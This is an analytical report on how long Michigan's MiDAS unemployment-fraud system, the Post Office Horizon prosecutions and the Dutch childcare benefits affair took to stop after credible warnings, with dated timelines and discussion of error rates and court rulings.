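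Outside pressure grew in the spring of 2015. Michigan Public (2015) reported on 22 April that the Sugar Law Center, a legal advocacy group, was suing over the lack of human oversight. The plaintiffs included the United Auto Workers union and seven individuals, according to Fox Business' *Suit*. Steve Gray, a law professor who later ran the agency, and a colleague sent a report to the U.S. Department of Labor. The copy Charette links to has the date 1 June 2015 in its file name. In Michigan Public's *Michigan's unemployment system is an automated mess*, Gray said that judges had dismissed almost every case he had seen and that the agency had not replied to him. On 1 July the Detroit weekly Metro Times published an investigation, *Criminalizing the unemployed*.

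| Event | Date | Time before or after 7 August 2015 |
|---|---|---|
| Judge Wheaton's ruling | 29 April 2014 | 15 months before |
| Judge Garn's ruling | 19 June 2014 | 13½ months before |
| Judge Bondar's ruling | 24 July 2014 | just over a year before |
| CSG's report on scanning | September 2014 | 10 to 11 months before |
| Judge Haugen's ruling | 6 January 2015 | 7 months before |
| Report of the federal lawsuit | 22 April 2015 | 15 weeks before |
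| Professors' report to the Labor Department | 1 June 2015 | nearly 10 weeks before |
| Metro Times investigation | 1 July 2015 | 5 weeks before |
| Labor Department's written objection | 4 September 2015 | 4 weeks after |
| Class action in state court | 9 September 2015 | nearly 5 weeks after |
| Labor Department's formal finding | November 2015 | about 3 months after |
| State auditor's report on MiDAS | 5 February 2016 | 6 months after |
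| State auditor's report on services to claimants | 11 April 2016 | 8 months after |

Some accounts get the order of events wrong. Charette writes that the agency stopped in September 2015, after federal pressure and a federal lawsuit that month, but the federal lawsuit dates from April. The September case was the class action over seized tax refunds, filed on 9 September according to the court register submitted to the Michigan Supreme Court (2021). The district court says the state auditor published a report in June 2015, but the Michigan Office of the Auditor General's *Archive 2016* lists the MiDAS audit under 5 February 2016. The auditor's own date is more likely to be right. The first authoritative finding, by the Labor Department, that automated fraud decisions broke federal rules came after the suspension, so it can't be used to measure a delay before suspension.

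### What the 93% error rate measures

In 2016 the agency and the Labor Department reexamined old fraud findings. The state reviewed 22,427 of the 53,633 cases that MiDAS had flagged and found that 20,965 of those reviewed, or 93%, were not fraud, according to Michigan Building Trades' *Enhanced state reviews take second look at 'false' unemployment claims* (2017).

The 93% figure measures how often the agency later withdrew an accusation that the computer had made on its own. It is not the share of all benefit claims that MiDAS got wrong, and it leaves out any real fraud that the software missed. The people whose accusations were withdrawn had not necessarily received the right amount, since someone can be overpaid because of an honest mistake.

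The 93% figure also does not apply to the 31,206 cases that the state had not yet reviewed, because the state had started with the cases that the computer decided alone. Staff had played some part in roughly 28,000 others. By May 2017 the agency had reviewed 14,454 of these, upholding 7,582 findings and reversing 6,872, or 47.5%, according to the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017).

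In 72% of those reversals, the original finding relied on averaging a worker's wages over a quarter, a method the Labor Department later disallowed. The agency reversed such findings unless the employer could supply weekly figures, so some of the reversed accusations may have been true but impossible to prove. The lower error rate suggests that staff caught some mistakes, though the two groups of cases may have differed in other ways, and nearly half is still a very bad error rate for accusations of fraud.

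Charette gives later totals of 40,195 computer-only cases, 85% of them wrong, and 22,589 cases with some human involvement, 44% of them wrong. That makes about 44,000 false findings, or 70% of the total. These totals include more cases than the agency had counted earlier, and it is unclear why. They count cases, not people. In 2017 the agency was reviewing about 50,000 cases involving about 40,000 people. Carr's figure of 40,000 wrongly accused people is probably too high, because it matches the number of people under review, which includes people whose fraud findings the agency upheld.

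In 2019 a federal appeals court attributed the 93% figure to the state auditor, but the plaintiffs' lawyers later conceded that they had taken it from news articles. The auditor's February 2016 report instead gave the share of appeals in which judges upheld fraud findings, which was only 8%. Open Minds' *Michigan's Automated Unemployment Claims System Wrongly Accused At Least 20,000 Of Fraud* (2017) presents this as a 92% error rate, although people who appeal are more likely than others to be innocent. Although the 93% figure was not available to officials in 2014, they could have counted the appeals they were losing.

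### Why Michigan stopped sooner

Michigan has the shortest lag of the four cases, though part of the difference comes from the choice of warning. Robodebt's five-year lag starts from internal advice, while Michigan's fifteen-month lag starts from a public ruling. Measured from the tribunal decision of March 2017, Robodebt's lag is two years and eight months, about twice Michigan's.

Moffet-Massey testified that she switched off auto-adjudication because staff told her that MiDAS was finding fraud in matters where she had not seen it before, such as late filing or registration. The district court found no evidence to contradict her, though she was a defendant and had an interest in appearing to have acted promptly. Judge Garn had ruled on this kind of case in June 2014, so if Moffet-Massey's account is right, the agency took more than thirteen months to act on a fault that one of its own appeals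 had exposed.

The plaintiffs argued that she had stopped only when the Labor Department told her to. The earliest correspondence on the issue in the court file is from September, and in it she insisted that the rules did not forbid automated decisions. An agency that had just given in to federal pressure would probably not have argued this. Officials may have spoken by phone earlier, since Gray's report had reached the department, but there is no record of it.

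The federal lawsuit is a more plausible influence. It was fifteen weeks old at the time of the suspension, and the state later asked the court to dismiss it, arguing that the use of MiDAS had ended, according to the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan's *Zynda et al v. Zimmer et al* (2016). Stopping therefore gave the state a legal argument, much as dropping Madeleine Masterton's debt helped the Australian government avoid a hearing. The approaching audit may also have mattered. The two audits' project numbers end in 15 and 14, probably for the years they began, so auditors may already have been asking questions.

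Finally, the change was easy to make. Staff could already carry out every step except generating the questionnaire, and the director could order the change without going to the governor or the legislature. But it meant giving work back to staff, and the agency had bought MiDAS partly to do without more than 400 workers, about a third of its staff. This explains why the agency could act quickly once the director had decided, but not why the decision took until August 2015. The staff reports are the only cause of that decision supported by sworn evidence, and the lawsuit probably made the director more willing to listen.

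### How much the public record can date

The court files show that Geskey objected, but not when. They are also incomplete, because they contain only what the parties submitted. The district court noted that the only relevant news articles in its record were from 2016 and 2017, although Michigan Public and the Metro Times had covered the problem before the suspension. According to a published summary of the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Sixth Circuit's decision in *Patti Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc* (2023), problems "arose" in August 2015, which would imply almost no lag before the suspension.

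Fifteen months is best read as a minimum, because agencies usually learn what auditors are finding well before the auditors publish. The agency's statistics are good evidence of how many accusations were wrong, but they don't show when anyone inside noticed. When the Free Press repeatedly asked in 2017 whether there had been a problem importing data, a spokesman replied that most of the leadership had changed since then.

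### From suspension to repair and retirement

The suspension did not help people MiDAS had already accused. On 4 January 2017, seventeen months after the suspension, the agency went to court to stop Cahoo from clearing her debt through bankruptcy. It withdrew the fraud finding about a month later.

Some of the old practices may also have continued by hand. One critic told Metro Times that staff were still following many of the same abusive standards. In May 2016, the judge in the federal lawsuit warned the state that ending the use of MiDAS would not resolve complaints about its questionnaires and notices. A month earlier, the auditor had found that the agency needed to explain fraud accusations better, according to FOX 17's *New state audit highlights state unemployment agency's alleged shortcomings* (2016). If these practices count as part of the harm, a safer end date is 1 February 2017,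 when the agency announced a settlement of the lawsuit, two years and nine months after Judge Wheaton's ruling.

Under that settlement, the agency agreed to keep using trained staff to decide fraud cases, to match wages to particular weeks and to delay collection during appeals, according to the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency reaches agreement in suit over computer-determined fraud cases* (2017). It also had to suspend collection on the automated findings and review them. The 2016 review had led to $5.4 million in repayments. Only 13% of the cases with staff involvement that the agency had reversed by May 2017 led to a refund, and in many cases the agency had never collected the penalty.

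Compensation for other losses took much longer. A state appeals court dismissed the class action in July 2017 because the plaintiffs had filed too late, and they appealed. The $20 million settlement received final approval in January 2024, nearly eight and a half years after the suspension. It covers about 3,000 people, according to Carr, or less than $7,000 each on average.

The agency went on using MiDAS throughout. Michigan Capitol Confidential reported that the state auditor later found the agency had programmed its fraud penalties wrongly, setting them too low in about half of cases and possibly missing $840 million. The agency signed the contract for a replacement in April 2023, and the new system has now fully taken over, according to Briscoe (2026) in *Michigan rolls out new unemployment system*. That happened in November 2026, twelve and a half years after Judge Wheaton blamed MiDAS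 for a false accusation.

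## Horizon, from the first known faults in 1999 to the end of prosecutions

The lag for Horizon is far longer than for Robodebt or MiDAS, and the Post Office still uses the software. The Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry (2025), led by the retired judge Sir Wyn Williams, found that even before the national roll-out began in about September 1999, some Fujitsu employees knew the software could show losses that had not happened. Most accounts give 2015 as the end of the prosecutions, but the inquiry found that the Post Office's own Horizon prosecutions ended in the autumn of 2013, which makes the lag up to two years shorter.

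The inquiry has so far published only this first volume, which mostly covers the victims and their compensation. It includes findings about what staff knew, but the supporting evidence will come in later volumes. By July 2026 Williams had sent warning letters to the people and organisations he intended to criticise in the second and third volumes.

### How a false shortfall became a criminal charge

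Branch staff keyed in each transaction on a touchscreen, and Horizon calculated from these entries how much cash the branch should have. If the software recorded a £5 sale twice, the branch would appear to be £5 short. Under the old paper system, subpostmasters could go back through the books and find a mistake. With Horizon, many for the first time had shortfalls they could not explain, according to Computer Weekly. Their contract had not changed, so they still had to pay for the shortfalls.

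Some subpostmasters paid the shortfalls until they could no longer afford to. Others declared that their cash matched Horizon's figure, which kept the branch open but meant signing a false account. When unexplained shortfalls came to light, the Post Office's security department investigated and recommended whether to prosecute, according to Computer Weekly's *Post Office investigators saw subpostmasters as enemies and thats what they became*. Anyone in England and Wales can bring a private prosecution, so the Post Office did not need to convince the police or a public prosecutor that a crime had taken place.

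The Post Office often charged people with both theft and false accounting. The inquiry's chair, drawing on his years as a barrister and judge, had no doubt that most defence lawyers would have advised that a conviction for stealing from a post office would probably mean prison, while a guilty plea to false accounting would probably bring a suspended or community sentence. Innocent people therefore had a strong reason to plead guilty. Afterwards the Post Office could sue them for the missing money or ask a court to confiscate their assets, and some went bankrupt.

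Public authorities brought the cases in Scotland and Northern Ireland, and they also relied on Horizon, continuing to do so for some years after 2013. The power to prosecute privately therefore only partly explains the prosecutions. The inquiry estimates that courts across the United Kingdom convicted about 1,000 people using Horizon evidence. Another 50 to 60 people, possibly more, were prosecuted but not convicted.

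### The presumption that computers work properly

Until April 2000, a prosecutor in England and Wales who relied on a computer record had to show that the computer had been working properly. Parliament repealed that rule, section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984, on the advice of the Law Commission. From then on, the courts presumed that a computer was working properly unless there was evidence that it was not. The change came a few months after Horizon's roll-out began.

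The presumption that a computer is working correctly saves time when nobody disputes it. In the Horizon cases, it meant that defendants had to find evidence of faults, although the records belonged to Fujitsu and the Post Office. Seema Misra, a subpostmistress from Surrey, was pregnant when she was sent to prison. Judges had refused all four of her applications in 2010 for material about the system, according to *The Post Office Horizon scandal* (2021), a chronology in a law journal.

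In 2021 the Court of Appeal concluded that the Post Office had treated shortfalls in unreliable accounts as "an incontrovertible loss" and had in effect required defendants to prove that nothing was missing. The Post Office had also failed to disclose the material they needed to prove this. The court noted that each conviction then seemed to confirm that Horizon was reliable.

Even a very accurate system could have produced enough false shortfalls to account for the prosecutions. If 14,000 branches each balanced their accounts once a week and Horizon got 99.99% of the balances right, about 73 of the 728,000 balances a year would be wrong, some showing false losses and others false gains. The Post Office prosecuted 51 people in 2006, according to Computer Weekly's *Post Office warned of software flaw in 2006*. Investigators looked only at branches with shortfalls, so a court could not tell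 from Horizon's overall accuracy alone whether a particular loss was real. It would also have needed to know how often subpostmasters stole.

### Were the warnings of 1999 credible at the time?

In 1999 the Post Office tested Horizon in 300 branches before introducing it in about 18,000. In June the executive council of the National Federation of SubPostmasters, which represented the subpostmasters who ran the branches, discussed the trial. The meeting report describes "difficulties and trauma" among subpostmasters and fears for their health, according to Computer Weekly's *Post Office and subpostmaster federation given huge red flag over Horizon problems*. Some members felt that "a tragedy was not far away". Subpostmasters also thought the software was poor and not designed for a large network. They wanted to know whether the federation would ask for a review or for a fresh start with different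 software.

This warning was dated and came from a competent source, and at least part of it reached someone who could act. Subpostmasters in north-east England had filled seven sheets with comments, which went to David Miller, the Post Office's programme director for Horizon. The tragedy that members feared was a breakdown in someone's health. The published extracts contain no statement that Horizon was showing losses that had not occurred, or that an innocent person might go to prison.

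Trials of a new system are meant to uncover faults, and people learning to use it often struggle to balance their accounts. Miller told the inquiry that he bitterly regretted what had happened but had learned of the problem only during the High Court trials of 2018 and 2019. A lawyer for the victims suggested to him that the difficulties he had seen in testing were the same ones subpostmasters later had before the Post Office prosecuted them. Both statements could be true, because a manager could have known that branches were failing to balance and assumed the staff were at fault.

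The Fujitsu employees knew specifically that Horizon could produce false losses and gains. Unlike a crash, a false balance is hard to notice because it looks like a correct one, and the Post Office would demand that someone pay any false loss. The inquiry has not yet said which employees knew, when they knew, or whether they told the Post Office before the roll-out. Their knowledge can therefore count as the first credible warning for Fujitsu, but not yet for the Post Office.

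The June warning was therefore credible evidence of poor software, but only weak evidence of false accounts. It gave the Post Office good reason to find out why the trial branches were not balancing before treating any shortfall as a debt, though it did not oblige the Post Office to cancel Horizon. There was time to investigate, because the plan was to install Horizon in about 2,000 branches by Christmas 1999 and then review it before a rapid expansion in January. Instead, on 28 July, about a month after the meeting, the Post Office entered into the agreement with Fujitsu that it has kept extending since, according to a Post Office contract notice.

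The inquiry found that complaints about false data began almost as soon as Horizon was in use, and grew louder and more persistent. Complaints about a new system usually fade as staff learn to use it and engineers fix the bugs, so the excuse that these were ordinary teething troubles became weaker every year.

### The warnings from 2003 to 2011

The expert evidence in the Lancashire case of around 2003 is the earliest evidence that clearly counts as a credible warning to the Post Office. The non-disclosure agreement that ended the case made this evidence harder for other subpostmasters to find. At about the same time, in January and March 2004, courts convicted Kamran Ashraf and Christopher Trousdale, who were later among the first people to clear their names.

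Other civil cases could have exposed the fault, but in at least one, Fujitsu employees testified for the Post Office. The judge who ruled on Horizon in 2019 said he had "very grave concerns" about the truthfulness of evidence Fujitsu employees had given in earlier civil and criminal cases. He sent the papers to the Director of Public Prosecutions.

In 2006 Mark Kelly, a subpostmaster in Swansea with a degree in computer science, ran an older accounting program alongside Horizon and compared the two. He found that when a customer paid by debit card for a particular kind of printed stamp, Horizon could record other items in the sale twice, leaving the branch short of cash. Other subpostmasters repeated the steps and got the same result. Kelly told his area manager and the Post Office helpline, and he says Fujitsu then called to say it had reproduced the bug and already knew about it. When he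 asked whether it would warn other branches, he says he was told, "No, we won't do that. We'll just let it carry on".

This is the most precise early warning, because any engineer could have repeated the steps. The Post Office terminated Kelly's contract that July, after auditors reported a shortfall of £13,000. However, the account of the telephone call depends on his memory about sixteen years later. The inquiry did not let the Post Office challenge the evidence that victims gave in these hearings, and Williams has so far made no findings on individual cases. A bug in one type of sale could not explain every shortfall in the country, but it was enough to disprove the claim that Horizon's data was always right, and people on trial that year needed to know about it.

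Computer Weekly's investigation in May 2009 made the pattern public. Until then the Post Office had told subpostmasters with unexplained losses that nobody else had the problem, and many had no way to check. Several formed the Justice for Subpostmasters Alliance that year. In November 2009 a court postponed a theft case because of questions about the software. The Post Office kept prosecuting, and Misra's trial took place in October 2010, seventeen months after the article.

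The Post Office replaced the original software with a new version, Horizon Online, in 2010. The new version also produced false losses from time to time, and prosecutors used its data in the same way, so the replacement was not a suspension. In 2011 a Post Office executive wrote in an email that Fujitsu could enter a branch's system remotely and "move money around", but that this had never happened. Remote access mattered because a missing sum did not prove theft by someone in the branch if Fujitsu could alter the branch's accounts. Post Office executives publicly denied for years that such access was possible, according to Asian Trader's *Parliament to launch inquiry into Post Office Horizon scandal compensation delays*.

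### The three months that ended the prosecutions

The forensic accountants at Second Sight published their interim report on 8 July 2013, and MPs questioned a minister about it the next day. The accountants concluded that several problems needed further investigation, but wrote that they had not so far found system-wide faults in the software, so the Post Office could present the report as good news.

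The next warning, which was much harder to dismiss, came from Simon Clarke, a barrister at Cartwright King, a law firm that worked on the Post Office's prosecutions. Clarke had spoken to Gareth Jenkins, the Fujitsu engineer who had been the Post Office's main expert witness. A transcript of the call shows that Jenkins knew of two bugs and could not be sure there were no others, according to BBC News' *Post Office 'misled and deceived me' says key lawyer*. Jenkins had already told Second Sight about both bugs. On 15 July, in *Advice on the Use of the Expert Evidence*, Clarke (2013) warned that Jenkins had failed to tell the courts what he knew, "in plain breach of his duty as an expert witness". Jenkins's evidence had been central to Misra's conviction.

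The Post Office decided to stop prosecuting people for Horizon shortfalls from October 2013, according to the barrister Paul Marshall in *July Compensation Hearings*. That was three months after Clarke's advice, comparable to the eight weeks the Australian government took to act on its Solicitor-General's opinion. Marshall traces the decision to a series of developments that began in 2010, but Clarke's advice is the most likely reason for the timing, because without a credible witness the Post Office would have struggled to answer any defendant who questioned the software.

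The people the Post Office had already convicted gained little from this. Cartwright King's review of past cases concentrated on those from 2010 onwards. The Post Office Project, an academic study of the lawyers' conduct, argues that Clarke had clear reasons to see that this cut-off was wrong. Three of the first six people whose convictions were quashed had been convicted before 2010. Marshall also says that the advice about Jenkins did not come out until 12 November 2020, more than seven years after Clarke wrote it and almost a year after the subpostmasters settled their lawsuit.

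### Why the Post Office said it trusted Horizon

In court the Post Office called Horizon "robust and reliable", and for over a decade it told Computer Weekly that no error in the system could cause the losses it blamed on subpostmasters. It could point to Fujitsu's expert, who vouched for the software, to the hundreds of defendants who had pleaded guilty or lost at trial, and to the support of the subpostmasters' own federation. George Thomson, the federation's general secretary, told a parliamentary committee in 2015 that the Post Office had "done nothing wrong" on Horizon.

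These reasons might have persuaded an executive in 2005 who had seen none of the internal evidence, but they were not independent of one another. The courts had relied on Fujitsu's witness and the Post Office's assurances, and many defendants had pleaded guilty because they feared prison. The federation had itself recorded the complaints of June 1999. It later told the inquiry that it had not known of significant problems and regretted believing the Post Office, Fujitsu and the courts.

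By the early 2010s the Post Office also had its own evidence against these claims, including the 2011 email about remote access. The inquiry concluded that a number of employees, some senior, knew or should have known that the original Horizon could produce errors. A finding that they should have known is weaker than a finding that they knew, and readers cannot judge it properly until Williams publishes the evidence.

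The Post Office kept defending the system after it had stopped prosecuting. In August 2013 it set up a mediation scheme, which drew 150 applications in 12 weeks. In 2015 it closed the scheme's working group and ended Second Sight's contract the day before the firm was due to deliver a second, potentially damaging report. Later that year a leaked email from the Post Office's IT support team described another bug that could cause false losses. A fix was planned for March 2016, but the Post Office did not warn the branches.

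### When the prosecutions ended

Sources disagree about when the Post Office stopped prosecuting people for Horizon shortfalls, but October 2013 is the better date for the decision to stop. The inquiry gives autumn 2013, and an earlier expert report for the Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry (2023) also took its sample of 22 prosecutions from the years 2000 to 2013. Computer Weekly says the prosecutions ran from 2000 to 2015. The Post Office says it has brought no private prosecutions since 2015, which is compatible with the inquiry's date because the statement may cover other crimes, such as thefts unrelated to Horizon, or cases already under way when the policy changed.

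The October 2013 date applies only to prosecutions by the Post Office in England and Wales. Public prosecutors in Scotland and Northern Ireland continued for longer, and the inquiry gives no final date for them. The Post Office also continued to demand money from subpostmasters after October 2013. According to the inquiry, it has used Horizon data to hold them liable for apparent losses "over the whole period since the roll out". Thousands had lost income or been suspended without ever being charged with a crime. If harm is measured by the demands for money, the demands were suspended later than 2013, and no published finding gives the date.

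### The judgment and the quashed convictions

The High Court ruled on 16 December 2019 that Horizon could cause false shortfalls. By then, the Post Office had not brought a new Horizon prosecution for about six years. About 555 claimants had brought the lawsuit. The Post Office had tried to have the judge removed halfway through the trial, which might have meant starting again, and it settled for £57.75 million five days before the ruling.

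The judgment did not clear anyone's criminal record. The Criminal Cases Review Commission, which investigates possible miscarriages of justice, began reviewing the cases in 2015 and sent 47 to appeal in 2020. On 11 December 2020 a Crown Court judge quashed the first six convictions, all based on guilty pleas, after the Post Office offered no evidence. In April 2021 the Court of Appeal ruled on 42 more cases and called the prosecutions an affront to the conscience of the court, a rare finding. Parliament quashed most of the remaining convictions in England, Wales and Northern Ireland by statute in May 2024, more than ten years after the Post Office stopped bringing such cases.

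### Horizon is still running

More than 11,500 branches still depend on Horizon. The Post Office tried to build a replacement itself, but delays to that project kept it from leaving Horizon before its contract with Fujitsu expired in March 2025, according to a Post Office contract notice. It later gave up on the project and decided to buy a system for up to £492 million, according to TechRadar's *Post Office confirms end of in-house NBIT system*. It has extended the Fujitsu contract to 31 March 2027 and may need another six to twelve months after that.

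The Post Office signed contracts for the new branch software in August 2026 but was still working out a timetable, according to its *All suppliers now in place for Horizon replacement programme*. Horizon will stay in use after Fujitsu leaves, because the consultancy Accenture will take over the existing system and run it while the new one is introduced in phases. Horizon is therefore a censored case for the lag to retirement, which is still growing.

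Horizon's retirement is a poor measure of how the Post Office responded to the warnings, because every branch needs some way to record its transactions, and in 2016 the Post Office's chairman said that changing the system carried "considerable risk". The Post Office could end prosecutions simply by deciding to. Software with known faults can be tolerable if staff check its results and nobody faces punishment on its evidence alone.

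Williams began the inquiry believing that the current version of Horizon, which dates from 2017, was far more robust than its predecessors. After hearing from Fujitsu and from subpostmasters who use it, he wrote that this assumption might "no longer be wholly justified".

### The lag for each pair of dates

The lags below are in years unless marked otherwise, and those in the last column are minimums, counted to early December 2026.

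| Warning | Horizon prosecutions stop (October 2013) | Last private prosecutions (2015) | High Court judgment (December 2019) | First convictions quashed (December 2020) | Retirement (still running) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Federation meeting, June 1999 | 14.3 | about 16 | 20.5 | 21.5 | 27.4 |
| Lancashire expert, around 2003 | about 10 | about 12 | about 16 | about 17 | about 23 |
| Kelly's bug report, by July 2006 | 7.3 | about 9 | 13.4 | 14.4 | 20.4 |
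| Computer Weekly, May 2009 | 4.4 | about 6 | 10.6 | 11.6 | 17.5 |
| Second Sight and Clarke, July 2013 | 3 months | about 2 | 6.4 | 7.4 | 13.4 |
| High Court judgment, December 2019 | already stopped | already stopped | – | 1 | almost 7 |

Dealing with Horizon took "over twenty years" if counted from the 1999 trial of the system to the judgment, or from the Lancashire evidence to Horizon's retirement, which has not yet happened. It took "about fifteen years" if counted from the trial to the end of the prosecutions. But people often use the same figure for the period from 2000 to 2015 in which the Post Office was prosecuting. That is how long the harm lasted, not how long the Post Office took to respond to a warning, and the two are similar only because the first complaints came so early.

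The best single estimate of the time to suspension is about ten years, from the Lancashire evidence to October 2013. Counting from June 1999 adds more than four years, but it requires treating a general complaint about a trial as a warning of false accounts. The longer figure will be the right one if later volumes of the inquiry's report show that Fujitsu told the Post Office about false losses before the roll-out.

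A similar starting point for Robodebt and MiDAS is the first known legal case in which someone challenged the method and the agency was a party. From that point, Michigan took fifteen months to stop and Australia took two years and eight months. The comparison is a little unfair to the Post Office, because it had received an expert's opinion, not a ruling. It had also paid to end the case before a judge could rule.

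## The Dutch childcare benefits affair, from officials' warnings to the end of the practice

For about ten years, the Dutch Tax Authority made parents repay a whole year's childcare allowance over small errors. The practice ended when the country's highest administrative court reversed its own case law on 23 October 2019, seven years after senior officials had warned a minister about the size of the debts. The affair also involved mass fraud investigations, a risk-scoring model and a blacklist. These had different histories, so no single interval from warning to suspension covers the whole affair. Most of the dates come from the Dutch House of Representatives, where a committee questioned ministers and senior officials under oath in November 2020.

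### The parts of the system

The childcare allowance began in 2005. The state pays it in advance, parents pay the rest of the cost, and families on low incomes get the most. The Ministry of Social Affairs sets the rules. The Tax Authority, which is part of the Ministry of Finance, pays the allowance and claims it back.

The Dutch call the full-repayment rule "all or nothing". A parent who could not prove they had paid their whole share of the cost, or whose contract lacked a signature, lost the allowance for the entire year. Suppose a year's childcare costs €10,000 and a family is entitled to 85% of that, or €8,500. The parents must pay the other €1,500 but can document only €1,300 of it. Under a proportionate rule, they would keep 85% of the €9,800 they can account for, or €8,330, and repay €170. Under the all-or-nothing rule, they would repay the full €8,500, fifty times as much. As late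 as 2018, the court upheld the loss of a year's allowance because a parent had not paid €190 of a €17,062 bill, about 1%.

If the Tax Authority decided that a parent had probably acted with malice or gross negligence, it refused a repayment plan based on income. The family in the example would then have to find €354 a month for two years or risk losing their car or home. The Tax Authority labelled 25,000 to 35,000 people in this way between 2012 and 2019. The government later checked a sample and found that 94% of the labels in it were unjustified by 2020 standards. Like Michigan's 93%, that figure should be read with caution, because it includes cases in which officials had not recorded their reasons properly.

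The group investigations began in 2013, after the media exposed a Bulgarian gang that had claimed Dutch benefits using fake addresses. That August the Tax Authority set up a team called CAF to pursue people who organised fraud, including childcare agencies. If the team suspected an agency, the Tax Authority could stop payments to all the agency's clients from a set date and demand many documents from each. In April 2014 it decided to do this to about 300 families who used Dadim, a childminding agency, more than a month before investigators inspected the agency. They found no evidence of fraud, but most of the families still lost their allowance and had to repay up to three years of it. The Tax Authority ended these group stops in mid-2016.

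The risk-scoring model, which was separate from the Dutch system SyRI, was trained on past applications that staff had marked as correct or incorrect. It used several dozen indicators, including whether the applicant was a Dutch citizen, to select new applications for staff to check by hand. In July 2020 the Dutch data protection regulator found the use of the citizenship indicator discriminatory, and dated the practice from March 2016 to at least October 2018. Switching off the model would have spared some families a check, but it would not have reduced the debts of parents found to have made a mistake, because the full-repayment rule determined how much they owed.

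The Tax Authority also kept blacklists of people it suspected of fraud. The Dutch House of Representatives excluded the blacklists and the use of nationality in risk profiles from its committee's remit, and the committee's report does not include the dates when officials stopped using the lists or the model.

### Warnings before 2013

In 2004 the Council of State, which advises on bills and is also the highest administrative court, recommended a clause that would let officials depart from the benefit rules in extreme cases. The government refused because it wanted the payments to be processed mechanically, without exceptions. The Council's advice was good, but it is too general to count as a credible warning, because nobody had applied the rules yet and the Council had not identified a specific fault.

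In 2009 the Tax Authority asked the State Advocate, the government's lawyer, whether it could cancel the allowance of parents who had not paid their share. He advised setting a lower allowance and judging each case individually, but called the stricter reading of the law "arguable". The Tax Authority chose the stricter reading because it thought it was dealing with fraud, and did not consult ministers. The Dutch House of Representatives lists this decision among the moments when a different choice could have prevented harm. The State Advocate's advice was a much weaker warning than the Robodebt advice of 2014, because he thought the government could defend the strict rule.

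The first credible warning came on 2 October 2012, when Peter Veld, the head of the Tax Authority, wrote to Frans Weekers, the state secretary (junior minister) for finance. The memo concerned parents who had used De Appelbloesem, a bankrupt childminding agency that had offered "free" childcare. Veld wrote that full repayment would cost them sums "similar to the level of a normal annual salary", that many parents were probably affected, and that the Tax Authority should not reopen years it had already settled. Weekers wanted to be even more lenient and collect only the contributions the parents had not paid. Officials gave him a plan for this on 17 December, and he agreed to it.

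Two days later, the Council of State upheld full repayment in another parent's case. Officials then reversed their advice, Weekers accepted the change in February 2013, and the Tax Authority began collecting the full debts in June. Veld's memo was dated, had a competent author and identified a specific problem, and it reached a minister who took it seriously. However, it described the rule as harmful rather than illegal.

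### Warnings from 2013 to 2016

In August 2013, officials at Social Affairs told their minister, Lodewijk Asscher, that many colleagues felt full repayment was "a very harsh penalty" for people who had not known the rules. Asscher asked for better information for parents. In December 2013 and June 2014, he received letters from and on behalf of De Appelbloesem parents, who owed from about €8,000 to more than €30,000. He replied with sympathy but said he could not intervene in individual cases. He later told the committee that these parents had been the tip of an iceberg, and that he should have asked what would happen if they were right.

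The Tax Authority also had doubts about its group investigations. In February 2014 Hans Blokpoel, its managing director, told colleagues that about 80% of a suspect agency's clients were "bad" and 20% "good". He had no data for this, but later said he had meant it as a warning that innocent people would suffer. Veld accepted the method anyway. The managers agreed that politicians should know about the problem. Telling them stayed on the managers' to-do list for a long time, but the House of Representatives found no evidence that anyone did so.

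The best chance to end the full-repayment rule early came that autumn. On 20 November 2014 Veld told the new state secretary for finance, Eric Wiebes, that the rule could cause parents serious financial difficulty. Wiebes wrote in the margin that he wondered why they had to repay everything. In December the Tax Authority sent Social Affairs a proposal to base the allowance on what parents had actually paid, except in cases of fraud. Wiebes agreed to call Asscher if Social Affairs refused. The ministry refused on 30 January 2015, but nobody told Wiebes, so he never called. Asscher said he had never seen the proposal.

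The Tax Authority's benefits managers decided in February 2015 to go on with proportionate allowances anyway, but the committee could not establish what became of this decision. In January 2016 Wiebes wrote again that it seemed reasonable to reclaim only the missing contributions. He called in the staff handling the case of another childcare agency, De Parel, and they convinced him that its clients had acted in bad faith.

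Two other things slowed the response. Since 2014 Asscher had been working on a new system in which the government would pay childcare providers directly. It would have prevented some future debts but done nothing for parents already in trouble, and by September 2016, 20,000 parents had childcare debts they could not pay off in the normal way. The government abandoned the plan in April 2018. The Tax Authority had a financial reason to keep checking strictly, because it received an extra €25 million a year for checks and had to recover that sum by reducing incorrect payments.

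### The Palmen memo and the Ombudsman's report

In November 2016 the National Ombudsman began to investigate the Dadim case after a lawyer for some of the parents complained. The Tax Authority's benefits managers asked Ms Palmen, the department's new coordinator for legal and technical standards, to examine the file. On 8 March 2017 the Council of State ruled that the Tax Authority had broken the rules when it stopped one Dadim parent's payments. Palmen finished her memo two days later. She wrote that the Tax Authority had acted reprehensibly, and recommended compensating the parents.

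The memo's later history comes mainly from PwC's *Reconstructie en tijdlijn van het ‘memo-Palmen’* (2021), which the finance ministry commissioned after members of parliament asked who had known about the memo. PwC interviewed 38 current and former officials and ministers. One manager called the memo important but asked for a change to one sentence, in which Palmen had said she would have advised against appealing in the case the Tax Authority had just lost. The new version said only that a different choice could or should have been made.

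The managers discussed the memo on 14 March at an away day, not at a regular meeting. Nobody sent it to the team's secretary, so it never entered the filing system. It also had no date, author, addressee or signature, which made it hard to recognise later. When auditors searched the Tax Authority's network drive for Dadim documents in autumn 2018, they checked the names of files and folders but not the contents, and missed the memo.

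PwC found that the managers responded to the memo by ordering a review of procedures and setting up a group to negotiate with the parents' lawyer. The group insisted that each family prove its entitlement before receiving any money, while the lawyer wanted one settlement for all her clients. She broke off the talks in June 2017. Palmen told the committee that examining each case individually contradicted her advice.

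The memo resurfaced on 4 June 2019, when Menno Snel, who had succeeded Wiebes, asked whether anyone had raised doubts about the Dadim file before. A colleague who knew Palmen contacted her, and she sent the memo that day. By the next day, officials had mentioned it in one of a set of briefing sheets for Snel. On 7 June they replaced that sheet with one on another subject, which removed the reference. PwC found no clear explanation for this. Some of the people it interviewed noted that the memo had not reached top officials in 2017, which was probably why later sheets left it out. Parliament received a version without the most important passages in October 2020 and the full text on 4 December, almost three years and nine months after Palmen wrote it.

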